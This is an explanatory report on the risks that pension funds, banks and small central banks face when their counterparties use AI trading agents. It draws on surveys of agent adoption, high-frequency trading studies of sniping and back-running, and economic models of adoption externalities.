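# Risks to Institutions and Countries That Do Not Use AI Agents When Their Counterparties Do

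## Who the non-adopters are and what they are exposed to

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying a bond or sending a payment, with little human involvement. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Banks, investment funds and companies have begun to hand tasks to agents, which affects their counterparties whether or not they use agents too. These counterparties can lose money to faster traders, sell when many machines are leaving the market at once, or accept worse terms in a negotiation. Agents rarely trade on their own yet, so most measured evidence on these losses comes from older settings, mainly fast automated trading on exchanges.

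A pension fund for a small city's employees might have two portfolio managers, an investment committee that meets once a month, and no agents. Every month it sells some government bonds to pay pensions, often to hedge funds, which invest with borrowed money and can bet on falling prices. If several of these hedge funds let agents read the news and place orders, the pension fund would notice nothing on an ordinary day. But if a government announced that it would borrow far more than expected, the agents would sell within seconds, and the price would drop before a portfolio manager had finished reading the announcement. The pension fund would then raise less money from its monthly sale, even though it did nothing differently.

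The hedge funds in this story have real counterparts, but the agents are hypothetical. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes government bond markets in which hedge funds borrow heavily and follow similar strategies across several countries. The Bank's market intelligence suggests that such funds helped push up the yield on French government bonds in the second half of 2026 as they cut their borrowing. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so anyone holding those bonds lost value. The effect on other markets, including British government bonds, was small.

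### The terms

A counterparty is the other party to a trade, loan, deposit or contract. When a pension fund sells a bond to a dealer, each is the other's counterparty. A bank's depositors are also its counterparties.

A non-adopter is an institution, person or country that does not use agents but deals with others that do. In the older evidence, the term covers traders without fast automated systems. The term applies to each activity separately, so a bank whose programmers use coding agents is still a non-adopter in bond trading if people set its bond prices.

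A market-maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. One might offer to buy a bond at £99.98 (the bid) and sell it at £100.02 (the ask). The four-pence difference, called the bid-ask spread, is how the market-maker makes money. If the bond is worth £100, a pension fund that sells £50 million of it gives up two pence on each bond, or £10,000 in all, to sell now instead of waiting for another investor.

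Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. The market is liquid if the market-maker takes the whole £50 million at £99.98. If the market-maker takes only £10 million at that price, and the fund sells the other £40 million at an average of £99.78, the sale costs £90,000 instead of £10,000.

Adverse selection is the loss from trading with someone who has more information or gets it sooner. Suppose a hedge fund has read an announcement that will lower a bond's value by 20 pence, to £99.80, and the market-maker has not. If the hedge fund sells the bond to the market-maker at £99.98, the market-maker loses 18 pence.

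Market-makers cannot tell in advance which customers know more, so they charge everyone. Let α be the share of trades that come from better-informed customers, J the amount by which their knowledge will move the price, and s half of the spread. The market-maker earns s on each ordinary trade and loses J − s on each informed one, and so breaks even when

(1 − α)s = α(J − s), which simplifies to s = αJ.

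With J at 20 pence and one trade in ten informed, s is two pence, as in the quote above. If faster readers of the news raise the informed share to one in two, s becomes ten pence, and the same sale costs the pension fund £50,000, even if the fund never deals with an informed trader. This arithmetic leaves out the market-maker's other costs. Market-makers can also use quick systems to keep their own quotes up to date, in which case they lose to informed traders less often and can quote a narrower spread. Faster technology can therefore help or hurt a slow customer, depending on whether the market-makers or the informed traders have it.

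### Who has adopted agents

The number of institutions that already face such counterparties depends on what agents are permitted to do. The most detailed British figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the three rounds covered different firms. Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

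The share of firms using agents falls quickly as the agents get more freedom. Of the firms, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9% were using agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within the coming year. The most common agents help with office work and write code.

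JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* story retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves to do research, but Hedgeweek reports in *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* that the firm wants its stock-pickers to test their ideas against AI, not take ideas from it. Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in giving that answer.

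Financial firms are giving agents more freedom. Large American banks have started to give them roles in trading, treasury and wealth management, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, though a role on a trading desk does not necessarily include authority to trade. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of how AI will change retail finance, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and predicts that consumers will soon have agents of their own. The 2% figure is for 2026 and may soon be out of date.

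Other surveys report far more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. The difference from the 2% figure is probably due to different definitions of autonomy. An agent that acts within preset rules has some autonomy, and nearly half of the British firms have agents of that kind.

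There is similar confusion about the best-known global figure. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that 52% of finance firms were "already using agentic AI". The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It combines the 29% of firms that were piloting agentic AI with the 23% that had gone further. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), used the word "experimenting". The survey question also covered agents in any part of a firm, and four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office tasks. The 52% therefore does not show how many firms let agents trade or make payments.

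The same survey gives the clearest view of which kinds of firm are ahead.

| Group of firms | Piloting agentic AI | Deployed beyond pilots | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs (technology-based finance companies) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Traditional institutions | 24% | 23% | 53% |
| 50 or more staff | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| Fewer than 50 staff | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| Advanced economies | 30% | 21% | 49% |
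| Emerging and developing economies | 29% | 26% | 45% |

Fintechs lead traditional institutions mainly in pilots and are almost level with them in deployment. Larger firms are ahead on both counts. In the last two rows, firms in poorer countries are slightly ahead of those in richer ones. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suspects that its sample explains this, since more of the fintechs that responded operate in poorer countries. For AI as a whole, firms in advanced economies lead, with 51% having reached the two most mature stages of adoption, against 32% in emerging and developing economies. Cost may explain part of the contrast. A firm can try out an agent cheaply on a model rented from a supplier, and 53% of the firms surveyed spend less than $100,000 a year on AI. Running AI across a whole business requires clean data and scarce specialists.

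All these surveys probably overstate adoption, because taking part is voluntary and firms keen on AI are more likely to volunteer. A British government survey from early 2025, cited in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of finance and real-estate firms used AI, whereas the most recent survey by the Bank and the FCA at the time had put the figure for finance at 75%. The government survey also found that, across the whole economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

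Pension funds are hard to classify as adopters or non-adopters because many hire outside managers to invest their money. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports a 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of 131 asset managers had built AI into at least one investment process and 18% had not done so at all. A pension fund that uses no agents itself may therefore have some of its money managed with AI, though few of these managers give it much independence.

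The widest gap is between private firms and public authorities. In the Cambridge survey, 28% of the 130 central banks and other financial regulators were at least piloting agentic AI, compared with 52% of firms. Among authorities in emerging and developing economies, 63% were still exploring AI or had barely begun, and 10% had reached an advanced stage with any kind of AI, compared with 33% in advanced economies. These answers mostly concern bank supervision and internal work, not currency trading. Even so, a small central bank in a poorer country fits the description of a non-adopter better than almost any private institution in the data.

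### High-frequency trading as a stand-in

If so few agents trade on their own, nobody can yet measure what trading agents cost the people who deal with them. The Bank of England is using scenarios and simulations to study the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The other option is to look at high-frequency trading (HFT), which already put slow traders opposite fast machines. HFT is automated trading by fixed or learned rules that competes on reaction times of thousandths of a second or less. HFT firms have operated for about two decades on exchanges that record the time of every order, so economists can work out who gained from whom.

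AI agents and HFT programs are both faster than people, but they work at very different speeds. An agent that has to read a document and choose an action usually needs seconds or longer, which is much slower than an HFT program and much faster than an investment committee. With either technology, the faster party acts on news before the slower party has updated its price or plan. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, attributed the new risks of agents mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace" (quoted in The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

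AI agents can also resemble HFT programs in how automated they are. Nobody approves each order an HFT program sends, so a faulty rule repeats until someone stops it. The comparison fits the 46% of British firms whose agents act within preset rules and the 2% whose agents have broader freedom, but not an agent that drafts a recommendation for a human trader.

HFT and AI agents also both lead firms to react to the same signals. HFT firms watch the same prices and often respond in the same direction, though most write their own programs and keep them secret. Agents may have even more in common, because many run on the same few models. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's. Firms that share a supplier may still make different decisions, because each gives its agents different instructions, data and limits. It is not yet clear how much those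 differences matter.

AI agents can do more than HFT programs, which limits the comparison. An HFT program trades on exchanges, follows a narrow strategy for a firm that specialises in it, and usually ends the day holding little or nothing. An agent can read a central bank's statement, draw up a plan and carry it out in places where HFT firms have never operated, by moving a company's cash to another bank or negotiating the price of a loan. An agent that manages a fund's investments can also keep selling for days, long after an HFT firm would have run out of things to sell. Evidence from HFT is therefore a good guide to what slow traders lose on exchanges, a poorer guide to large, prolonged sales, and almost no guide to deposits and contracts.

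When prices fall suddenly, an HFT program has only the prices to go on. An AI agent could also check the news, find no reason for the fall and buy, which would steady the market. But many agents could read the same alarming report and all sell, which would deepen the fall. We cannot tell from experience with HFT which is more likely.

### How the costs reach a non-adopter

A slow trader loses on each deal at an out-of-date price, and pays wider spreads when market-makers protect themselves against faster customers. Adopters have little reason to weigh these losses when they decide to use agents, so economists would look here for an externality, a cost to others that the decision-maker does not count. Agents that share models or signals can sell together and turn a small piece of news into a large fall in prices, a danger the Bank of England raised in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's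 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Where a country's currency trades thinly, such selling can push down the exchange rate within minutes, and the country's importers and central bank bear much of the cost. Foreign funds can also withdraw from such a country's bonds and shares faster than local buyers can replace them. Banks are exposed through their own customers, whose agents may move deposits to get a better interest rate or time payments in ways that drain a bank's cash during the day. People and small firms are exposed directly when they negotiate a loan, an insurance policy or a supply contract with a counterparty whose agent has read more and can bargain for as long as it takes.

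## What slow traders lose to faster ones

When news arrives, the prices already posted on an exchange are out of date until the traders who posted them withdraw them. Sniping, or latency arbitrage, means trading at one of these outdated prices before it can be withdrawn. Economists have measured sniping closely, but only among high-frequency trading (HFT) firms on exchanges, so all the figures below are about HFT, not AI agents.

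### One snipe, step by step

Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a slow trader has an order waiting on the exchange to sell it at $10.01. The trader might be a small market-maker that also offers to buy at $9.99, or a pension fund that wants to sell and hopes to avoid paying the spread. Then the price of a futures contract on the whole stock market jumps in Chicago. (A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a later date for a price agreed now.) The jump means the share is now worth $10.05.

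The slow trader's computer detects the change and sends a message to cancel the offer, but a faster firm's order to buy at $10.01 reaches the exchange first. The exchange matches that order with the waiting offer, and the cancellation arrives a moment too late. On 1,000 shares, the faster firm gains $40 at the slow trader's expense.

Market-makers expect to be sniped from time to time, so they widen their quotes to cover the losses. The break-even formula for adverse selection applies here too. It gives a half-spread of s = pJ, where p is the chance that the next trade is a snipe and J is the size of the price jump.

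If p is 0.2 and J is 5 cents, s is 1 cent, as in the quotes above. In ten trades of one share each, the market-maker earns 1 cent on each of the eight ordinary trades and loses 4 cents on each of the two snipes, so it breaks even. If p rises to 0.4, s rises to 2 cents, and every investor who trades at the market-maker's prices pays twice the spread, including investors who have never lost a race.

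The value of p depends on how often news moves the price compared with how often ordinary investors trade. A sniper can't profit from a jump smaller than the half-spread. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) therefore counts an opportunity only when the midpoint between the bid and ask has moved more than one cent past the previous quote.

### Why news that everyone sees still pays the fastest

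A sniper, who trades against a market-maker's outdated quotes before they can be updated, can profit from public information alone. In the usual account of adverse selection, by contrast, the market-maker loses to a customer who knows something that others do not. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the sniper's profit to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

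Suppose five equally fast firms see the futures price jump at the same instant. One of them, a market-maker, has an offer to sell at the old price and sends a message to cancel it. The other four each send an order to buy at that price. The five messages reach the exchange in random order, so the cancellation arrives first only one time in five. The other four times, the market-maker sells at the old price and loses money, even though it was as fast as its rivals.

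This also explains why slow traders can keep offering prices. With a 5-cent jump and a 1-cent half-spread, a successful snipe is worth 4 cents. A fast firm that posts the quote loses those 4 cents four times in five, or 3.2 cents on average. It also gives up a one-in-five chance of sniping someone else's quote, worth 0.8 cents on average, so posting costs it 4 cents per jump compared with sniping. A slow trader loses the full 4 cents every time, but it gives up no sniping profit because it could never have won a race. Both therefore need the same spread to break even. In theory, a slow market-maker can stay in business, and the investors who pay the spread bear the cost of sniping.

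Budish and his co-authors estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the New York fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. Similar links connect thousands of other assets, and the total is hard to infer from the estimate for one pair.

### Counting the races in London

Ordinary exchange data record trades and quotes but not failed attempts, so researchers cannot see who lost a race, or even that there was one. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used data from the Financial Conduct Authority, where two of them worked. The regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015 about shares in the FTSE 350, Britain's 350 largest listed companies. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the replies that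 told traders they were too late.

A race required at least two participants to act on the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. At least one of them had to be trying to trade, not just to cancel an order. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

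The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was five to ten microseconds. Races in one share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an average day, and 22% of the day's trading volume changed hands in that time. A typical race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. Races in FTSE 350 shares were worth about £132,000 a day in total.

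Those profits equal 0.42 basis points of all trading volume (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). Since racers do not pay this cost to themselves, the profits can also be measured against only the volume outside races, which gives 0.53 basis points. Investors paid a half-spread of just over 3 basis points on average, so removing the races would cut the cost of trading by about 17%.

These results depend heavily on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race.

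| Time window for a race | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of FTSE 350 volume | Cost as a share of all volume | Saving on trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds on average) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

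A longer window includes firms that are fast but not among the fastest, which is reasonable for measuring what slower traders lose, but it also includes some orders that only reacted to an earlier trade. The main estimate is conservative about counting such orders, so the true cost could well be higher than 17%.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated a worldwide figure of about $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, by applying the London rate to share trading on other exchanges. The estimate ignores differences between markets, such as the many competing exchanges in the United States, and covers only shares. Futures, government bonds and currencies probably have races too, because they also have prices that move together.

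### Who supplies the prices that snipers take

Six firms won 82% of the London races. They took about 80% of the volume traded in races and supplied about 42% of it. All other firms took about 20% and supplied about 58%. Four of the six mainly sniped, taking five times as much volume in races as they supplied. Their trades against quotes from firms outside the six were the largest flow, at about a third of all race volume.

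Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races where they had a quote at stake, compared with 35% for the top six. The best guess in the paper is that by the time a slower firm works out that its price is wrong, it has already received notice of the trade.

Being fast is only a partial defence. Another 17% of race volume came from the four snipers trading against the other two leading firms, which did more market-making. In races, the top six lost 1.7 basis points on the prices they supplied and other firms lost 1.9. Outside races, the top six earned 0.35 basis points and other firms earned 0.15. Overall, the slower firms lost 0.30 basis points and the top six lost 0.09, so slower suppliers did worse than the simple model predicts. These figures compare each price with the market price ten seconds later. Over a shorter interval, the suppliers make small profits.

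The firms outside the top six probably include banks and brokers handling orders for pension funds and other clients. A client that has to sell may accept a small average loss on a waiting order, because selling at once costs about 3 basis points. The London data identify firms but not their clients, so they cannot show how much of the loss reaches investors through waiting orders and how much through wider spreads.

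### The estimate since 2015

The London figures are hard to update because public data from other exchanges omit failed messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trading at the Chicago exchange group CME, where distinct trades often occur within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public feed is not enough to confirm it.

Share trading has grown a great deal, however. According to *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026), about $1.1 trillion of US shares traded each day in 2025, about half of it on exchanges. Exchange trading would therefore total roughly $138 trillion over 250 trading days. At the London rate of 0.42 basis points, sniping would cost about $5.8 billion a year on US exchanges alone, which is more than the 2018 estimate for the whole world. This calculation is rough because it applies a 2015 London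 rate to America ten years later, and because exchange volume includes opening and closing auctions, where traders cannot snipe.

Investors can also trade at out-of-date prices in dark pools, which are trading venues that do not display orders. Many dark pools take their prices from an exchange, and if that price is slightly late, a fast trader can profit from the difference. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of such trades 96% to 99% of the time. The sums are much smaller than on exchanges. An earlier estimate put the potential profits in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

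### When rain slowed the fastest traders

Sniping profits measure what the fastest traders earn, but finding out whether other people's costs would fall if those traders lost their advantage takes an experiment. The weather between Chicago and New York provided a natural one. Microwave links carry prices between the two cities about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable. The first link opened at the end of 2010, and only a small group of trading firms had access in 2011 and 2012, partly because the American regulator restricted the number of licences. Heavy rain and snow interrupted the microwaves and forced these firms back onto the cable.

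Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, compared trading costs in New York when the links were working and when storms had cut them. During the storms, adverse selection fell by up to 7% and trading costs by up to 5%. According to a 2016 draft of the study, they matched rainfall readings, taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route, with trading in 100 popular exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares). Heavy rain usually lasted less than an hour, but spreads still narrowed.

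The result held when the test used only rain in Ohio, where all the microwave routes pass but few financial firms have offices, so the effect of gloomy weather on traders in Chicago and New York is unlikely to explain it. Costs in the Chicago futures market did not change during storms. This is also consistent with the microwave explanation, because new information mostly travelled from Chicago to New York, and the quotes going out of date were in New York.

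In the winter of 2012–13, one of the microwave companies began selling the latest prices to anyone for a modest fee, and others followed. Rain then stopped affecting trading costs. In the three months after the change, spreads and adverse selection were lower and trading volume was higher than in the three months before. This comparison is weaker evidence than the storms because other things could have changed that winter, but both suggest that unequal access to the latest prices raises trading costs.

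Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency trading firms, argued that the study supported his industry because costs rose while only a few firms had microwave links and fell back once the technology spread. This is a fair account of the American result, and it is encouraging for non-adopters. A pension fund could benefit without a microwave link of its own, since it paid less once its market-makers had caught up, but it paid more during the two years before they did.

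Equal speed did not end the races, however. The London races in 2015 were between firms so evenly matched that the six that won most often also accounted for 87% of the losses. The rain study also does not quite fit the simple model, in which fast and slow market-makers need the same spread and equal speed should change nothing. This may be because many market-makers have no interest in sniping. A faster connection saves them some losses to snipers, and they give up no sniping profit by quoting, so they can offer narrower spreads.

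### Large orders

A household that buys a few hundred shares usually gets all of them at the best price on offer. A pension fund that wants a few hundred thousand would use up the shares available at that price and move the market. Large investors therefore use programs that cut an order into small pieces and trade them over hours or days. Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang (2025) point out in *Large orders in small markets* that the cost of such an order depends on both its size and how long it takes, and that market-makers adjust their behaviour in response. For these investors the spread matters less than the price impact of the whole order. Fast traders may increase that impact if they notice a large order is under way.

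van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High‐Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, followed this process in Sweden, where the exchange published who made each trade. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, gives the details. The authors had the order records of four large Nordic and Dutch investors from January 2011 to March 2013. From these they reconstructed 5,136 orders in leading Swedish shares. The average order was worth $2.2 million, consisted of 156 separate trades and took a little over four hours.

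At first, ten large HFT firms tended to take the other side of an order, selling when the investor was buying. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they changed direction and bought as well, in larger amounts than they had sold. Economists call this back-running, in which a trader detects an order in progress and joins it, whereas a front-runner trades ahead of the order. In similar market conditions when none of the four investors was trading, the firms also took the other side of price movements but did not later join them, which suggests that the change of direction was not a coincidence.

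Orders cost more when fast traders joined in heavily. A one-standard-deviation increase in such trading was associated with $4,480 of extra cost to the investor and $850 of extra profit to the HFT firms, so most of the extra cost did not go to those firms as profit. On an average order, $4,480 is about 20 basis points, or roughly 40 times the cost of sniping in London. Van Kervel and Menkveld warn against reading this as cause and effect. The fast traders mostly joined orders from investors who had good information about a company, and the price would have moved against those investors anyway as the information came out.

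A regulatory change in Canada that made high-frequency traders less active comes closer to an experiment. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used it to study large investors' costs. Bid-ask spreads widened, but large orders moved prices less, especially orders from well-informed investors. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute about two-thirds of the competition that large orders faced to high-frequency traders unwinding positions they had taken on as market-makers, and one-third to back-running. The published abstract associates fast trading with lower costs for small, uninformed trades and higher costs for large, informed ones.

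A pension fund that sells shares every month to pay pensions falls between these groups. Its orders are large, but they are not based on news about any company, so a fast trader has little reason to expect the price to keep falling after the fund finishes. The fund also risks predatory trading, in which others sell ahead of it and buy back cheaply from it at the end, but the Swedish study did not find this pattern. The funds that lose most to back-running are probably those that pay for research and trade slowly on the results. Part of their loss goes to ordinary investors on the other side, who get a price closer to the share's real value.

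### What automation has given slow investors

Sniping and back-running are costs of a system that made trading much cheaper overall. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of its quotes in 2003, which encouraged trading by computer programs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports their finding that spreads narrowed and quotes became more informative. The improvement was clearest in the shares of large companies. Slow investors also traded at the narrower spreads, so they benefited without doing anything.

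Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. High-frequency trading became common only in the late 2000s, so the large savings came mainly from replacing people with computers, before firms were competing over microseconds. Some of the later competition over speed also helped. When the Swedish exchange offered faster connections, market-makers were the main buyers, and liquidity improved. But in New York, the firms with microwave links mostly used them to trade against prices that other traders had posted.

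Boehmer, Fong and Wu studied algorithmic trading in 42 countries. On average, it made shares easier to trade, made prices more accurate and lowered large investors' trading costs, which appears to conflict with the Canadian and Swedish results. It also increased short-term price swings. Much of the disagreement may arise because their study covered all kinds of automated trading, including the programs that large investors use to place their own orders, whereas the Canadian and Swedish studies focused on the fastest firms.

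The benefits in the 42 countries were weaker for small companies' shares. These shares may trade too rarely for automated market-makers to compete over them, which is more likely to be the main reason than sniping. In London, FTSE 250 shares, which are smaller than those in the FTSE 100, averaged only 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had almost none. Sniping cost more per pound traded in these shares, at 0.80 basis points of volume outside races, compared with 0.49 in the FTSE 100. But their spreads were several times wider, so removing the races would have cut trading costs by only 11%, compared with 19% for the largest shares.

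### The balance for a slow investor

The writer Michael Lewis called the American stock market "rigged" in a 2014 book about high-frequency trading, while Harts called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London estimates give some support to both. A household that buys £5,000 of shares pays about 27 pence because of sniping, which is too little to affect its savings. A pension fund that sells £50 million of FTSE 350 shares pays about £2,700 because of sniping, out of a total spread cost of roughly £16,000. If it sells that much every month, it loses about £32,000 a year, which is probably a small cost for a fund of that size.

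Back-running could cost the fund much more. If the fund were well informed and fast traders joined its order as heavily as in the Swedish example, it could pay an extra 20 basis points, or £100,000 on £50 million. But this estimate is based on an association and may overstate the cost that fast traders caused.

A typical slow investor is almost certainly better off than under the human market-makers of the early 1990s, but pays perhaps a fifth more to trade than they would in an equally automated market without races between fast traders. The evidence is strongest for small investors in large companies' shares, who have gained the most from automation, and weakest for large funds, where studies disagree even on whether fast trading raises or lowers costs.

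AI agents could change this balance because they can race to trade on written news such as court rulings, whereas HFT programs react mainly to prices and other data that a computer can read in microseconds. In the formula, p would rise because more trades would be snipes, and J might rise too, since such news can move a price by much more than half a tick. Markets in which people still set most prices, such as many company bonds, could lose the most at first. The microwave episode suggests that the extra cost would shrink once market-makers also had agents, but slow investors would pay it until then.

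## Why adopters do not count the costs they impose

A hedge fund considering a faster trading system, or an AI agent to place its orders, compares the price with the extra profit it expects. It has no reason to include the slightly wider spread that pension funds will pay once market-makers have one more fast customer to guard against. That cost is an externality, like pollution from a factory. When an activity harms others in this way, people do more of it than they would if they had to pay for the damage.

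It is less obvious that slow traders' losses are external costs, because a fast trader often gains what a slow trader loses. Economists have studied this question mainly through theory. Most of the models below describe high-frequency trading or trading in general, and a few describe AI. None measures what real AI agents cost other firms.

### The adoption model

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models how financial institutions decide whether to become fast. A fraction α of them pay C for fast technology and the rest stay slow. Fast institutions see news about a stock before they trade and always find a trading partner. Slow institutions do not see the news and find a partner only with probability ρ, because good prices disappear before they can reach them. Each fast institution earns φ(α) from trading, before subtracting C, and each slow one earns ψ(α).

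An earlier draft, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2011), describes the trading in detail. The share turns out to be worth ε more or ε less than people expect. Every institution has its own reason to buy or sell, such as a pension fund's need for cash, and trading in that direction is worth δ to it. Dealers cannot tell fast customers from slow ones, so they set one price for buyers, equal to the share's average value when somebody wants to buy it. When more customers are fast, a buyer is more likely to have seen good news, so the price is higher. Sellers get a lower price for the same reason. Both φ and ψ therefore fall as α rises.

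An institution gains from adopting if φ(α) − ψ(α) is greater than C. Adoption stops when

φ(α) − ψ(α) = C,

at which point fast and slow institutions do equally well once the fast ones have paid for their technology.

In this model, adopters cause harm without being careless or malicious. If there are a thousand institutions, one more adopter makes prices very slightly worse for each of the other 999. The total harm can be large, but the adopter bears almost none of it. A fund that knew the exact size of this harm would still adopt, because staying slow would cost it money and nearly all of the benefit would go to others.

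The result can be bad for everyone. For example, when ε = $1, δ = 90 cents and ρ = 0.9, each institution expects to make 81 cents per trading opportunity if all are slow. A single institution that becomes fast makes $1, so each is tempted to adopt. But if all of them become fast, each makes only 45 cents, even if the technology is free. Dealers then know that every buyer has seen good news, so they charge the full $1 extra. Institutions stop trading when the news and their own needs point in opposite directions, which happens half the time. An institution that goes back to being slow while the others stay fast makes nothing. Biais and his co-authors compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and show that it arises whenever ρ is above one half.

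### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose institutions earn, in millions of pounds a year,

φ = 12 − 8α and ψ = 6 − 2α, and the technology costs C = 3.

Before anyone adopts, every institution earns 6. The first adopter earns 12 and pays 3 for the technology, which leaves it with 9. Others follow until the gap in earnings between fast and slow institutions, 6 − 6α, falls to 3, the price of the technology. This happens when the share of adopters, α, reaches 0.5. A slow institution then earns 5, while a fast one earns 8 and pays 3, so every institution is left with 5, which is 1 less than before anyone adopted.

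Average earnings across all institutions, after paying for the technology, are

W = α(φ − C) + (1 − α)ψ = 6 + α − 6α².

This is highest at α = 1/12, so the best outcome has a few adopters. The first adopter gains 3 and costs the others 2 in total. The harm from each further adopter is 8α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 6α, which grows as adoption spreads. Once half have adopted, the next adopter gains nothing and costs the others 5, four-fifths of which falls on institutions that have already adopted. With a thousand institutions, each existing adopter loses £8,000 and each non-adopter £2,000, which is too little for any of them to notice.

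A tax of 2.5, equal to the harm done at the best level of adoption, would fix the problem. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. An institution would then adopt only if the gap were at least 5.5, and adoption would stop at 1/12.

| | Nobody adopts | No tax | Tax of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that adopts | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Earnings of a non-adopter | 6 | 5 | 5.83 |
| Earnings of an adopter, after costs and tax | – | 5 | 5.83 |
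| Tax raised per institution | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Average earnings, including the tax | 6 | 5 | 6.04 |

If the government divided the revenue equally, every institution would end up with 6.04, slightly more than if the technology had never existed. Without a share of the revenue, a non-adopter would still lose 0.17.

Cheaper technology makes things worse in this example. If C falls from 3 to 1, adoption rises to five-sixths and everyone is left with 4.33, because once adoption settles, fast institutions net the same as slow ones, and slow institutions earn less with each new adopter. This matters for AI agents because a firm can rent a model for very little. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar effect outside finance: firms that replace workers with AI ignore the demand they destroy for rival firms, and more productive AI widens the gap between what each firm chooses and what would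 be best for all.

### The pressure to adopt

In the worked example, each new adopter makes adopting less attractive to the next institution. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes, and adoption settles at a single level.

The gap between fast and slow institutions can also grow as adoption spreads, which makes their decisions strategic complements. In the model of Biais and his co-authors, this depends on which group trades more often, because a worse price does most harm to those who trade most. When slow institutions find a partner less than half the time, fast institutions trade more and lose more from each new adopter, so the gap shrinks. When slow institutions usually find a partner and many others are already fast, the gap grows. Fast institutions then trade only when the news agrees with their own needs, while slow ones trade more often than that, at worsening prices,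 until they stop altogether.

In a second invented example, φ = 10 − 4α, ψ = 8 − 8α and C = 4, so the gap φ − ψ is 2 + 4α. If nobody has adopted, adopting brings in an extra 2 but costs 4, so nobody starts and everyone earns 8. If everybody has adopted, giving up the technology would save 4 but lose 6, so nobody stops. Everyone then earns 2, and anyone who stayed slow would earn nothing. Both outcomes are stable. The market also balances at α = 0.5, but this balance is unstable, because one more adopter would lead everyone to adopt and one fewer would lead everyone to stop.

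An institution in this position may buy technology that it would rather nobody had. In a 2013 draft, Biais, Foucault and Moinas describe "investment waves", in which institutions invest in speed "just to keep up with the others". In the 2011 draft, the institutions also differ in size. Large ones trade in more markets and spread the cost over more trades, so they adopt first and the smallest stay slow. When the gap is growing, each new adopter lowers the size at which adoption is worthwhile, so medium-sized institutions have to follow.

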